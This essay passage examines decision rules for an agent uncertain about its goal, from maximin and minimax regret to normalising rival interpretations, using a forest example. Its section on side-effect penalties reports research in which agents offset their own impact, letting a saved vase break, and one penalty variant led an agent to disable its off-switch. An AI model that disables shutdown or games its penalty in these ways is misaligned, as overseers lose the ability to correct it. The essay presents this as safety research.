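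The two kinds of caution lead to different choices when the investor already owns the asset. At a price of 0.45, a maximin investor sells, because 0.45 for certain is better than a worst case of 0.3. Bewley's investor keeps the asset, because she sells only if selling is better under every distribution, and if the probability is 0.6, the asset is worth more than 0.45. She would not buy it at that price either if she did not own it. Her safe position is whatever she has now, whereas the maximin investor's is a certain sum of money.

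Inertia also blocks exchanges between people. Two of Bewley's decision makers will bet on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is above the highest the other gives it. If one says 0.3 to 0.6 and the other says 0.5 to 0.8, they don't bet because their ranges overlap. Bewley thought this realistic, because people disagree all the time but rarely bet outside casinos and race tracks.

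### A forest that is already declining

So far, the forest has stayed the same unless the agent did something to it. Suppose instead that it is declining, and that over the next ten years it will lose 3 points on tree count, 2 on native species and 4 on soil, whatever else the agent does. If zero means the forest as it is today, the scores become:

| Action | Tree count | Native species | Soil stability |
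|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| Clear dead wood | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 7 | −10 | −2 |

A rule that forbids any loss under any interpretation now forbids all three actions, including doing nothing. Lotteries don't help, because every action loses on soil. The agreement restriction still gives an answer if its default is doing nothing, since the differences between the rows are the same as before. Maximin also gives an answer, because some action always has the highest worst score. The first rule fails because it sets a fixed limit on harm, measured from a point that the agent may be unable to maintain.

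Critics of the precautionary principle make the same complaint. The principle comes from environmental and health policy and holds, roughly, that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against a serious threat. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that its strong versions are paralysing, because they forbid risky steps and every option carries risks, including not regulating. He thought the principle seemed to give guidance only because people attend to some risks and overlook others, partly because they feel losses relative to the status quo more keenly than forgone gains.

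The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that preferring whichever act is less likely to end in a fatal outcome conflicts with a few other conditions on rational choice, including that the agent can rank all its options. An agent that follows the agreement restriction doesn't rank all its options, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But such an agent needs some other way to choose between options it can't rank, which is why Bewley's theory needs a status quo.

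Daniel Steel, another philosopher, defended the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that a usable version must specify how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it must be, before a precaution is called for. It also must not recommend a precaution that it would itself rule out. If a version rules out everything, Steel blames its thresholds and recommends looking for a version that recommends something. Among the precautions that a version can consistently recommend, he prefers the less costly ones.

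In the declining forest, a ban on losses of more than 4 points allows only inaction, but raising the limit to 5 also allows clearing. Steel's reply keeps the principle coherent, but whoever applies it to the forest has to decide whether a 5-point loss on soil is serious. If the zero point changed again, the thresholds would have to change too.

### The sushi and the vase

The forest as it is today and the forest as it would be if left alone are different baselines, and researchers who study side effects have compared the two kinds in small simulated worlds. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) reward an agent for its task and subtract a penalty for how far the world has moved from a baseline. Their preferred penalty, relative reachability, is the average amount by which the agent's behaviour has made other states of the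 world harder to reach, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised more than breaking one.

In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square, and the route that leaves the dish alone is no longer than the one that knocks it off the belt. In the vase test, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. These are the results for the standard form of relative reachability, in which states that take longer to reach count for less:

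| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world as it was at the start | takes the dish off the belt | saves the vase |
| Inaction | the world if it had never acted | leaves the dish alone | saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if it had skipped its last action | leaves the dish alone | saves the vase |

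If the baseline is the starting state, the person's meal counts as an irreversible change, so the agent prevents it. An agent in the declining forest that used today's forest as its baseline would have a similar incentive to stop every natural change, including ones nobody minds. If the baseline is inaction, the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, so the agent collects its reward and then lets the vase break, which researchers call offsetting.

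Both failures were worse than having no penalty. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unwanted one, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, while agents with the badly chosen baselines scored 0. Krakovna and colleagues designed the tests to expose bad incentives, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the failures would occur elsewhere. One penalty passed the sushi test for the wrong reason. It measured only whether the agent could get back to the starting state, which was always impossible, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

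### Attainable Utility Preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline as part of a method called Attainable Utility Preservation. The agent has its main reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, which may be random. For each auxiliary reward, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could collect in the long run, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward alone. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's adjusted reward is

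R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The penalty is large if an action changes how well the agent could pursue many other goals. The idea is that an action that ruins the agent's chances at many arbitrary goals probably also ruins its chances at the one the designer meant. In the experiments, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

The numerator depends on the choice of ∅ but not on the zero point of any auxiliary reward, because a constant added to the reward cancels when one value is subtracted from the other. The denominator does depend on the zero point in this version, though dividing by the penalty of some mild action would remove that dependence too.

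Turner and colleagues add up changes across the auxiliary goals, so no single goal can rule out an action by itself, but λ can still paralyse the agent. In most of their test worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. No auxiliary reward is attainable after that, so the fraction equals 1 and the adjusted reward is 1 − λ. At their default λ of 0.67, the agent gets 0.33 for finishing its task. If λ is above 1, the adjusted reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

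The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its own off-switch can pursue nearly every goal better than if it were shut down, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this. In their tests, a version that penalised only losses did disable the switch. The full method passed all five tests. Switching to the inaction baseline brought back offsetting, and switching to the starting-state baseline made the agent block a moving pallet it should have left alone. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change can also discourage improvements. For example, an agent would be penalised for building a tree nursery that made many goals for the forest easier to achieve.

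### Where doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Both groups therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, with and without its last action. This penalizes the agent for the broken vase but creates a new problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that goes shopping. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. The agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and it gets no credit for closing the door behind it.

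Closing the door is also offsetting, but in this case we want it. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent should undo the side effects of steps towards its task, but not the results the task was meant to achieve. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both, while the stepwise baseline encourages it to undo neither.

In other settings, inaction is unsafe. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent judged against this baseline would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

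Lindner and colleagues describe another way a penalty can cause paralysis. In a chaotic environment, almost any action, even moving about, makes the details of the world quite different from what they would otherwise have been. An agent that penalises all such differences will do nothing unless λ is small, but with a small λ it may no longer avoid the harms that matter. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences. They conclude that a penalty must take some account of which changes are good, bad or neutral.

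Armstrong raises a similar objection in *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*. He calls the baseline methods too "syntactic" because they encode "don't move too far from a baseline" and contain nothing about which side effects people mind. In both the sushi and vase tests, for example, a belt carries an object to its destruction, but we want the agent to save only the vase, because eating sushi is good and breaking a vase for no reason is bad. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase test, the reward for saving the vase supplies that information. If the agent had no such reward and was just passing the belt on its way somewhere else, an inaction baseline would give it no reason to save the vase. Armstrong's alternative is to learn from what usually happens, but this relies on the world getting on adequately without the agent, which isn't true of the declining forest.

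The status quo may still deserve some weight because people have shaped it. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that the state of the world when an agent arrives is evidence of what people want, since they have spent a long time improving it and, as a species, evolved to suit it. They define baseline value as the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and call anything lower detrimental. The expectation averages over the designer's uncertainty about her own preferences, so on the original forest numbers, clearing dead wood would count as beneficial, with an expected score of 5.54 above the baseline.

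Marklund and colleagues also separate small harms from large ones. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline but doesn't cause a catastrophe. They measure how far an outcome falls from the baseline towards what they call orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. If orthogonal value on soil were −100, the one point that clearing loses there would be only a hundredth of that distance, but it is still enough for a veto under the agreement restriction.

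Their baseline is a world without the agent, which can differ from one where the agent is present but idle. If the forester dismissed her staff when the agent took over, the woodland is tended in the first world and untended in the second.

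## How can an extreme or implausible interpretation decide the outcome?

The soil-stability interpretation has a credence of 0.01, but it can decide the forest agent's action in two ways. One is the veto that stops a maximin agent from clearing dead wood, however small the soil loss or the credence.

Both numbers matter to an agent that maximises expected score. Suppose the soil scores were 1,000 times larger, perhaps because someone recorded soil loss in grams instead of kilograms.

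| Action | Tree count (0.60) | Native species (0.39) | Soil stability (0.01) | Expected score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear dead wood | 6 | 5 | −1,000 | −4.45 | −1,000 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 10 | −8 | 2,000 | 22.88 | −8 |

The soil column now lowers the expected score of clearing by 10 points and raises that of planting by 20, so the agent plants. A factor of 89 would have made the two scores equal. Evidence can still change the agent's choice, because clearing scores higher again once the credence in soil drops below about 0.0009. But for any credence above zero, a large enough factor would make planting score higher.

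### The job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi objected to the first route in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a review of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls had used maximin to argue for his principles. Harsanyi describes a New Yorker who is offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of the first is a dull job, and the worst outcome of the second is death in a plane crash. Under maximin she must therefore stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the Chicago job. An expected-utility maximiser would weigh the risk of a crash against the benefit of the better job. If the loss from dying were 10,000 times the gain from taking the Chicago job, both measured against the dull job, she should fly whenever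 the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 10,000.

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement, because a contingency keeps its full influence on the decision however small its probability becomes. In the forest example, the agent does nothing when the credence in the soil interpretation is one in a million. If the credence is exactly zero, that interpretation is dropped and the agent clears the wood, gaining at least 5 points under either remaining interpretation.

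Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid probabilities by adopting maximin. If a person can choose freely between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins and one that pays $100 if she loses, picking the first in effect gives the candidate at least an even chance. In the same way, he says, a follower of maximin acts as though the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one. This does not quite fit the forest example, because the worst interpretation for clearing is soil and the worst for planting is native species, and no single set of credences can make both nearly certain. Whatever credences the agent has, at least one of clearing and planting has an expected score of 0.125 or more. So an agent that must pick a single action and does nothing makes a choice that no set of credences would justify, which is a more serious fault than the one Harsanyi describes.

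Rawls remarked that maximin is clearly not a suitable general guide to choice under uncertainty (quoted in Mandle 2015, *Maximin rule of choice*). He applied it to what he called the original position, in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Three features of that situation give them reason to be cautious. They have no basis for assigning probabilities to the places they might end up in. They care much more about securing certain basic interests than about any further gains, and some of the principles on offer could leave those interests unsecured.

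The forest case fails Rawls's second and third conditions, because the gains from clearing are worth having and losing one point on soil is not a disaster. It meets the first if the agent has no real grounds for its credences of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The Lavaland case comes closer to meeting all three, since the robot's training map contains no lava, a shorter route is worth little, and driving into lava may destroy the robot.

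Harsanyi replied that maximin gives reasonable answers only where expected utility gives nearly the same ones. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* makes a related point about Rawls's second and third conditions. Someone who finds everything below a certain income unacceptable, and doesn't care about anything above it, will take that income whenever she can get it. The odds are irrelevant to her, so she doesn't need a special rule for uncertainty. This seems right for the extreme case. In Lavaland, a large enough penalty for lava would also keep a robot that maximizes expected reward away from it, but someone would have to think of lava and choose the penalty, which the designer in that experiment had not done.

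The argument about choice is also separate from the argument about fairness. Rawls's theory of justice judges a society by how well its worst-off members do, and Harsanyi objected that this would give a scarce antibiotic to a dying cancer patient instead of one it would restore to health. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called this principle of fairness and the maximin rule for choice "two very different things". An agent choosing between interpretations needs only the rule for choice, and Rawls's reasons for favouring the worst-off person are not reasons to favour the worst interpretation.

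### Fanaticism

Critics of expected value make a similar complaint about the second route, which they call fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, illustrates it with a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 gift. One would spend the money on bednets and certainly save one life. The other would fund speculative research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

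An extreme interpretation can decide the outcome even when its stakes are finite. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than a certainty of getting v. Maximizing expected value implies this, because εV is greater than v whenever V is greater than v/ε. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a negative version, in which for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

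Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that the reaction is reliable. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a 1 in 100 chance of being false as on one with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper gives a more direct argument based on a series of small trades. Swapping a 99.99997% chance of 10³⁰ units of value for a 99.99996% chance of 10⁴⁰ looks like an excellent deal, because it gives up almost no certainty and multiplies the prize by ten billion. But after 9,999,999 such trades, the trader is left with a 0.00001% chance of an enormous prize. If every trade was an improvement, and improvements add up, this last gamble is better than the sure thing she started with.

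Someone who dislikes the conclusion has to refuse one of the trades or deny that improvements add up. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, extend this to a choice among three options for every theory of uncertain prospects. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither must give up transitivity, which means that it sometimes ranks one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third. Expected value is reckless. Maximin is timid, because an agent following it would not risk one point on soil even if clearing brought a million times the gains in tree count and native species.

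Wilkinson discusses two common ways of avoiding fanaticism: ignoring outcomes with small enough probabilities, and capping utility so that further value adds less and less. He argues that avoiding fanaticism makes rankings of options depend on tiny differences in probability or on events that no choice can affect. If utility levels off as the total value in the world rises, for example, the case for a gamble can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, since their lives are part of the total. Russell and others have disputed arguments of this type, and Wilkinson (2023) defends the premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that fully satisfying the intuition against fanaticism is incompatible with three plausible principles: that preferences should not run in circles, that a minimal dominance principle should hold, and that any outcome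 could be made better or worse.

The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) rejects the demand for a consistent theory. It argues that formal decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. People can do this because they have judgement to fall back on, so designers would need to give an artificial agent something equivalent.

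These defences do not show that the agent should plant trees just because someone recorded soil loss in grams. In the argument from small trades, each prize is more of the same good, so a larger number means more value. Points on soil and points on native species measure different goods, and each column's unit is arbitrary until someone sets an exchange rate. The factor of 1,000 should not affect the decision if it only reflects a choice of unit, but it should probably have a large effect if it means that erosion would bury a village under a landslide.

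### Putting interpretations on one scale

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Average utilitarianism judges a population by its average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism judges it by the sum. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the outcome depends on the population size at which we assume the stakes are equal for both theories. If we assume they are equal in a world with one person, then in a world of billions the stakes are far larger for the total view, which decides almost every choice even if we think it is unlikely to be right. If we assume they are equal in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view decides instead.

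MacAskill and colleagues propose to rescale each theory by some statistic of its own scores, before weighting by credence. Range normalisation gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Variance normalisation gives every theory the same variance, which comes to the same thing as dividing its scores by their standard deviation. Both remove the factor of 1,000, because it multiplies the statistic by as much as it multiplies the scores. These are the expected scores when we apply each method to the three forest actions:

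| Action | Soil × 1,000, no normalisation | Range | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear dead wood | −4.45 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 22.88 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

The agent goes back to clearing dead wood, and the last two columns would be the same if they were calculated from the original soil scores. The drawback is that range normalisation gives more influence to interpretations under which little is at stake and less to those under which a lot is at stake. In the original table, the soil scores spanned only 3 points and the native species scores spanned 13, but normalisation gives both the same span.

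These methods aim to give theories with equal credence equal influence, which MacAskill and colleagues call equal say. They make this precise by treating a theory's scores as the coordinates of a point in space. A theory that scores every option the same cannot affect any decision, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest point where all the scores are equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, giving every theory the same say means giving them all the same standard deviation. If distance is instead the largest gap in any one coordinate, it means giving them all the same range. A second argument, drawn from voting, starts from complete uncertainty about how credence will be divided. A tiny increase in the credence of any theory should then improve the expected decision by the same amount, measured by that theory's scores, and only variance normalisation achieves this.

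Equal say is open to dispute. It is hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a theory, as opposed to a person, and if a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps an agent should represent it that way. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They also assume that every theory gives numerical scores whose differences are meaningful.

Someone must also decide which options to include when calculating the statistic. The table used only the three available actions, which is called narrow normalisation. Suppose the agent loses the option of doing nothing, which it would not have chosen anyway. With two actions left, normalisation gives every interpretation the same gap between its better action and its worse one, so the decision becomes a vote weighted by credence. Planting wins by 0.61 to 0.39, and the agent switches from clearing to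 planting. MacAskill and colleagues prove that every narrow method can also produce cycles, in which the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

They prefer a broad normalisation, which covers all the decisions the agent might face and lets an interpretation treat some decisions as more important than others. The probabilities for those decisions come from the agent's prior, its credences before it had any evidence, so that the scale does not shift as the agent learns. This may be a problem for an agent that has just adopted a new world model, because its old prior may not include the options it can now see.

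MacAskill and colleagues reject range normalisation because it gives too much influence to theories that sort all options into two classes. They imagine Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scores range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. When a murderer comes to her door, range normalisation treats lying to save her family as being as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony, so she must not lie, even though she has only 1% credence in the prohibition.

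Something similar could happen in the forest if the soil interpretation were replaced by one on which "preserve" means "do not touch", still at a credence of 0.01. Suppose that across all possible decisions, scores on tree count and native species run from −1,000 to 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. After range normalisation, clearing gains about 0.003 from those two interpretations and loses 0.01 on the "do not touch" interpretation, so the agent leaves the forest alone. Under variance normalisation, clearing gains 0.056 from the first two, and its loss on the third depends on how many options leave the woodland untouched. If half of them do, clearing loses 0.02 and the agent clears. If only one in a hundred does, clearing loses 0.10 and the interpretation held at 1% decides the outcome again. Variance normalisation is more resistant than range normalisation, but how much protection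 it gives depends on the share of options that leave the woodland untouched, and nobody knows how to count the options.

Armstrong, who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, reported in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search had in a certain sense failed, because they found no clearly best method. He also noted that any method unaffected by irrelevant options either lets one interpretation dictate the outcome or passes up an improvement that all of them would accept. Bargaining between interpretations can avoid the problem of scale, because its outcome need not depend on the units in which each interpretation measures value.

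### Dropping the least credible interpretations

A maximin agent could also leave out interpretations it considers too unlikely. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that does this with models of how the world works. It adds models to a list, from most to least credible, until their total credence exceeds a level β between 0 and 1. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over that list.

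With β = 0.95, the procedure selects the tree-count interpretation first, for a total of 0.60, and then native species, for a total of 0.99. That exceeds 0.95, so it leaves out soil. The worst scores are now 0 for doing nothing, 5 for clearing the dead wood and −8 for planting, so the agent clears the dead wood. With β = 0.995, a total of 0.99 is too low, so soil stays on the list and the agent does nothing.

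Trimming solves both original problems when it drops the soil interpretation, because neither the veto nor the factor of 1,000 can then affect the choice. But it drops interpretations regardless of the stakes, so it would ignore even a 1% credence that clearing will cause a fatal landslide. It also has the sensitivity that Wilkinson complained of. With β = 0.98, moving half a percentage point of credence from native species to soil makes no difference, but moving a whole point restores the veto.

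A more serious weakness is that the result depends on how the agent counts interpretations. "Tree count" is vague, so the agent might split it into 100 variants, each with a different minimum trunk width for a tree. Suppose each variant has a credence of 0.006 and gives the three actions the same scores as before. Native species now has the highest credence, at 0.39, and soil ranks second, at 0.01, ahead of every variant of tree count.

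| How the agent divides its credence | Interpretations kept at β = 0.95 | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tree count 0.60, native species 0.39, soil 0.01 | Tree count, native species | Clear dead wood |
| Tree count in 100 variants of 0.006 | Native species, soil, 92 variants of tree count | Do nothing |
| Tree count in 100 variants of 0.006, soil in 2 variants of 0.005 | Native species, 94 variants of tree count | Clear dead wood |

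In the second row, the agent drops eight variants of its most credible interpretation, with a combined credence of 0.048, and keeps another interpretation with a credence of 0.01. The forest and the evidence about what the forester meant are unchanged. Splitting tree count into 61 variants would have been enough to produce the veto. In the third row, the agent also distinguishes two kinds of soil damage, and the veto disappears. The same problem can arise with models of the world, but as the agent gains experience, its credence shifts towards the models that predict well. Watching the forest does little to show which interpretation the forester intended, so a poor division of credence may never be corrected.

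The agent could merge interpretations that give every available action the same scores. This works for exact copies, but real variants would differ slightly, and someone would have to decide how similar two interpretations must be before the agent merges them. Trimming separately for each action is more reliable. Each action is valued at the highest score it reaches or exceeds on interpretations with a total credence of at least β, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. With β = 0.95, clearing gets 5 and planting gets −8, so the agent clears. Splitting tree count into 100 variants doesn't affect this, because the rule adds up the credence of everything above a given score and never ranks one interpretation against another. The rule still ignores how bad the remaining 5% could be, so a landslide at 1% would count for no more than under ordinary trimming.

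## Do minimax regret, alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity rules give up less?

Under maximin, the forest agent doesn't clear dead wood because it looks only at each action's worst score. Decision theorists have proposed less severe rules for the same kind of uncertainty. With the original forest numbers, the agent clears the wood under minimax regret. It also does so under alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity, but only for some values of a parameter that someone has to choose.

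### Minimax regret

According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951, in the same work where he called maximin "ultrapessimistic". An action's regret under interpretation i is mᵢ − sᵢ, where sᵢ is the action's score and mᵢ is the score of the best available action. The agent picks the action whose largest regret, maxᵢ (mᵢ − sᵢ), is smallest. In the forest, the best available scores are 10 on tree count, 5 on native species and 2 on soil.

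| Action | Regret on tree count | Regret on native species | Regret on soil stability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Clear dead wood | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The agent clears the dead wood. The soil interpretation no longer blocks clearing, because no action helps the soil much and clearing gives up only 3 points there. It could still block clearing, whatever its credence, but only if clearing lost more than 8 points on soil, where previously a loss of more than 1 was enough.

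The agent doesn't need a default action either. If we add 10 to every soil score, the best score also goes up by 10, and the regrets stay the same. But the unit matters, and multiplying every soil score by 1,000 would make the agent plant.

An agent that can divide the woodland can reduce its largest regret from 4 to 3.06 by clearing 13/17 of the land (about 76%) and planting the rest. Its expected score is then 4.92, compared with 4.55 for maximin's best mixture and 5.54 for clearing everything.

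*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) recommends minimax regret for public policy, a setting close to the agent's. Manski is an economist known for work on partial identification, where the data and some credible assumptions narrow the truth to a set of possibilities but not to one. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't shrink the set. Interpretations that behaviour alone cannot distinguish form a set of this kind. Stronger assumptions would shrink it, but Manski warns that they also make the conclusions less credible.

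His main illustration is a choice between two medical treatments. Suppose the evidence puts the survival rate between 0.50 and 0.60 for treatment A, and between 0.45 and 0.90 for treatment B. Maximin picks A because its lowest possible rate is higher. But choosing A could lower the survival rate by as much as 0.40 compared with B (if B's rate is 0.90 and A's is 0.50), while choosing B could lower it by at most 0.15 compared with A. Minimax regret therefore picks B. If the planner can split the patients, minimax regret gives B to a fraction 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73% of them. The same formula gives the forest agent's split, since planting beats clearing by at most 4 points and clearing beats planting by at most 13. Maximin gives every patient A even when splitting is possible, because both treatments do worst in the same case, when both rates are at their lowest. The forest is different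 because clearing and planting do worst on different interpretations.

Medical research also defaults to the status quo. In the usual analysis of a trial, doctors keep the existing treatment unless the data reject the hypothesis that the new one is no better. The convention allows a 5% chance of wrongly adopting the new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly keeping the old one. Manski objects that the theory of testing doesn't justify this asymmetry, and that the convention ignores how much patients lose from each mistake. Regret multiplies the probability of each mistake by its size and treats both kinds alike.

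Maximin can also make an agent ignore evidence. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies someone who has to answer a yes-or-no question from data of unknown quality. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first, and she sees one signal pointing to "yes". The signal's reliability could be anywhere from 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, to 1. Under maximin, she assumes the worst reliability and ignores the signal. Under minimax regret, with squared error as the loss, she raises her probability of "yes" to 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 that would be right for a worthless signal and the 1 that would be right for a perfect one.

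The agent would face this problem if it found an old note of the forester's that seemed to favour tree count. A minimax-regret agent would give the note some weight, but it would learn slowly from many such notes. Che and colleagues show that with n signals of fixed, informative quality, the error shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n) for some constant C, whereas it shrinks exponentially in n if the quality is known. Cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore takes about four times as much data when the quality is unknown, compared with twice as much when it is known.

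Minimax regret also keeps acting when two interpretations are exact opposites, but this is not much of an advantage. Suppose an agent's available actions score from −3 to 5 on an interpretation U, and therefore from −5 to 3 on its opposite, −U. An action that scores s on U has a regret of 5 − s on U and 3 + s on −U. These are equal at s = 1, so a minimax-regret agent picks an action that scores 1 on U and −1 on −U. A maximin agent would do nothing. The minimax-regret agent would make the same choice even if it were 99% sure of −U, and would then probably do slight harm.

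### An option the agent never chooses

Suppose that the agent could also spray the slopes with concrete. This would hold the soil in place and ruin the woodland, so it scores −20 on tree count, −20 on native species and 20 on soil. The best available soil score rises from 2 to 20, which changes the regrets:

| Action | Regret on tree count | Regret on native species | Regret on soil stability | Largest regret |
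|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Clear dead wood | 4 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Plant fast-growing trees | 0 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Spray concrete | 30 | 25 | 0 | 30 |

The agent doesn't spray concrete, but it switches from clearing to planting, which lowers its expected score from 5.54 to 2.90. It would still clear if concrete scored below 9 on soil, do nothing between 9 and 13, plant between 13 and 32, and spray the concrete above 32. So an option that a minimax-regret agent doesn't choose can paralyse it or change which action it takes.

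Such choices violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change the choice among the existing ones. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that the violation is very common under minimax regret. Removing an option can also change the choice among the others. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of the three is removed, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two. When maximin ranks single actions, adding or removing an option never changes the order of the others, because an action's worst score doesn't depend on what else is available.

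*Econometrics For Decision Making* defends the violation on the grounds that it never leads to a dominated choice. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. Planting is not dominated, since it beats clearing on tree count and soil. This makes planting defensible, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to abandon clearing because of an option it rejects.

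Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker version of the principle. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) collects several sets of axioms for the rule. One axiom, as *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* explains it, concerns a new option that some existing option matches or beats in every scenario. Adding such an option cannot change the decision unless the agent picks it. Regret is measured against the best score in each column, so an option that never sets a new best leaves the other options' regrets unchanged. If concrete scored 2 or less on soil, adding it would change nothing. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that this protects minimax regret from the decoy effect, where people change their minds after seeing an option that is plainly worse than one they already had.

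Stoye goes further and treats violations of the full principle as the mark of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the decision maker does not reduce to a single probability distribution. This makes sense because an agent that used its credences to minimise average regret would be maximising its expected score. The best score in each column would add the same amount to every action's average regret, so having concrete as an option could not affect the choice between clearing and planting.

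The problem is more serious for a machine than for a doctor comparing two treatments. A doctor's list of options is short, and a committee has usually agreed on it. An agent that searches for its own options may find thousands, and each one that does extremely well under some odd interpretation raises the regret of every other option under that interpretation. A more inventive agent would therefore choose differently from a less inventive one, even if both seriously considered the same actions. Someone could also steer the agent by suggesting an option they knew it would reject.

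### Counting the best score as well as the worst

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a different compromise in 1951. As *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) states it, the agent chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and values each action at

α · minᵢ sᵢ + (1 − α) · maxᵢ sᵢ.

With α = 1 this is maximin, and with α = 0 the agent considers only the best possible outcome. In the forest, clearing has a value of 6 − 7α, planting 10 − 18α, and doing nothing 0. The agent plants if α is below 4/11 (about 0.364), clears if α is between 4/11 and 6/7 (about 0.857), and does nothing if α is above 6/7.

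The rule uses only the highest and lowest scores of each action. Clearing's score of 5 on native species could be anything from −1 to 6 without changing clearing's value. Credences don't affect the value either, so soil stability lowers it as much at a credence of one in a million as at 0.01.

Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, gave axioms for alpha-maxmin expected utility, a more general version of Hurwicz's rule. The agent has a set of probability distributions, works out each action's expected score under each one, and gives weight α to the lowest result and 1 − α to the highest. Hurwicz's rule is the special case in which the set contains every possible distribution, including those that put all the probability on one interpretation.

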